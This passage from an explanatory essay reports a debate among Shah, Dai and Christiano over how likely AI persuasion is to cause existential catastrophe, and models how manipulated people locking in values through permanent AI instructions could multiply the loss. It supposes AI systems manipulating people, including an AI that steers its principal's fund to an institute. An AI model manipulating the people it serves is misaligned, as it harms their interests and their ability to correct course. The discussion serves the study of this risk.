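In a separate exchange with Dai, Shah gave a lower number for a narrower question. He estimated the chance that AI persuasion would cause an existential catastrophe (one that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential) and that solving this one problem would have prevented it. He guessed that a failure of alignment was about 100 times as likely to cause such a catastrophe. Dai calculated that if the alignment risk was 10%, this put the risk from persuasion at 0.1%, and Shah agreed that this was about right. Dai himself thought alignment failure was between one and five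 times as likely as persuasion to cause a catastrophe, which on the same assumption would put the risk from persuasion between 2% and 10%.

Shah had warned that his numbers were "very fake", but he gave reasons for a low one:

- Several things all have to go wrong. People must choose to make AI very persuasive, defences must fail or go unused, and the damage must be catastrophic.
- He expected that equally long conversations about other dangers would turn up between 10 and 300 risks that sounded just as plausible, and they can't all be likely to decide humanity's fate.
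- A world that let persuasion get so far out of hand would probably be bad at cooperating in general, so some other problem might ruin it anyway.

The last reason lowers the benefit of solving the problem but not the amount of influence that manipulators would capture. Shah's one in a thousand also leaves out partial losses. If humanity were certain to lose exactly 5% of its potential to manipulation, the chance of catastrophe would be zero, but the expected loss would be 5%. Shah's and Dai's views could therefore be closer together than their estimates of one in a thousand and 50%.

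### How lock-in multiplies the loss

Christiano said that his first 10% came mainly from people's ability to lock in a view that isn't the best one, rather than from ordinary failures of deliberation. He called this one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He didn't fully explain his reasoning, but the repeated model suggests why lock-in would matter so much to someone who expects people to recover.

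If the manipulator stopped recruiting and δ was 0.15, half of the captured influence would return within five years and 95% within 20. Much slower recovery could still succeed if humanity had time. At only 1% a year, more than 99% of the captured influence would return within 500 years. Christiano has guessed that each year's delay in settling space reduces the future's value by about a billionth, so a 500-year wait would lose about half a millionth of it.

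That works only if nobody makes an irreversible decision first. Christiano imagined people deliberating for ten years, or perhaps a generation, before making the big choices, and admitted that even this might be unrealistic. After 25 years at the same slow rate, 78% of the influence would still be captured. If people then gave their AIs permanent instructions, a mistake that would otherwise have been corrected over time would last indefinitely.

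The same effect appears in the one-off model. If Henrik's AI gives the institute 5% of what remains in his fund each year and Henrik changes his mind after five years, he has lost about 23% of the fund. If he instead binds the whole fund to the institute on day 11, he loses all of it, more than four times as much, even though the director was no more persuasive.

The long-run result can change even if only a minority of captured principals lock in their new values. In the first row of the table, the manipulator's side settled at 3.6%. If one captured principal in ten makes the change permanent, the locked-in share can only grow. After an early adjustment, the manipulator's side grows by about 3.5% a year while it is still small, doubling roughly every 20 years, and in the model it keeps growing until it holds all the influence.

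Whether many people would choose lock-in is disputed. Dai expects some to do so for social reasons. In groups that reward loyalty to a cause, some members might ask their AIs to make them more faithful, and others might copy them to avoid losing status. This could happen gradually, through a series of seemingly harmless requests, or in a sudden wave.

Shah agreed that people would want AI's help with such status contests but doubted that most would give up the ability to change their minds. The views that win status change over time, so a person who wants to keep winning it has a reason to stay flexible. That reason is good for someone who consciously seeks status but weaker for a sincere convert, who may see any future change of mind as a betrayal.

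Christiano also thinks people link the danger too closely to totalitarian governments, which he considers a small part of it. He isn't sure a totalitarian society would handle binding commitments worse than a global democracy would. Citizens who are free to make permanent decisions could each make a bad one.

Shah added that it wouldn't be hugely terrible if a few people locked in bad values, as long as the vast majority did not. He was counting people rather than their influence. If the few were five of the ten who each direct 2% of the world's influence, they would lock in how a tenth of that influence is used, and the almost eight billion other people couldn't get that tenth back even if they kept an open mind.
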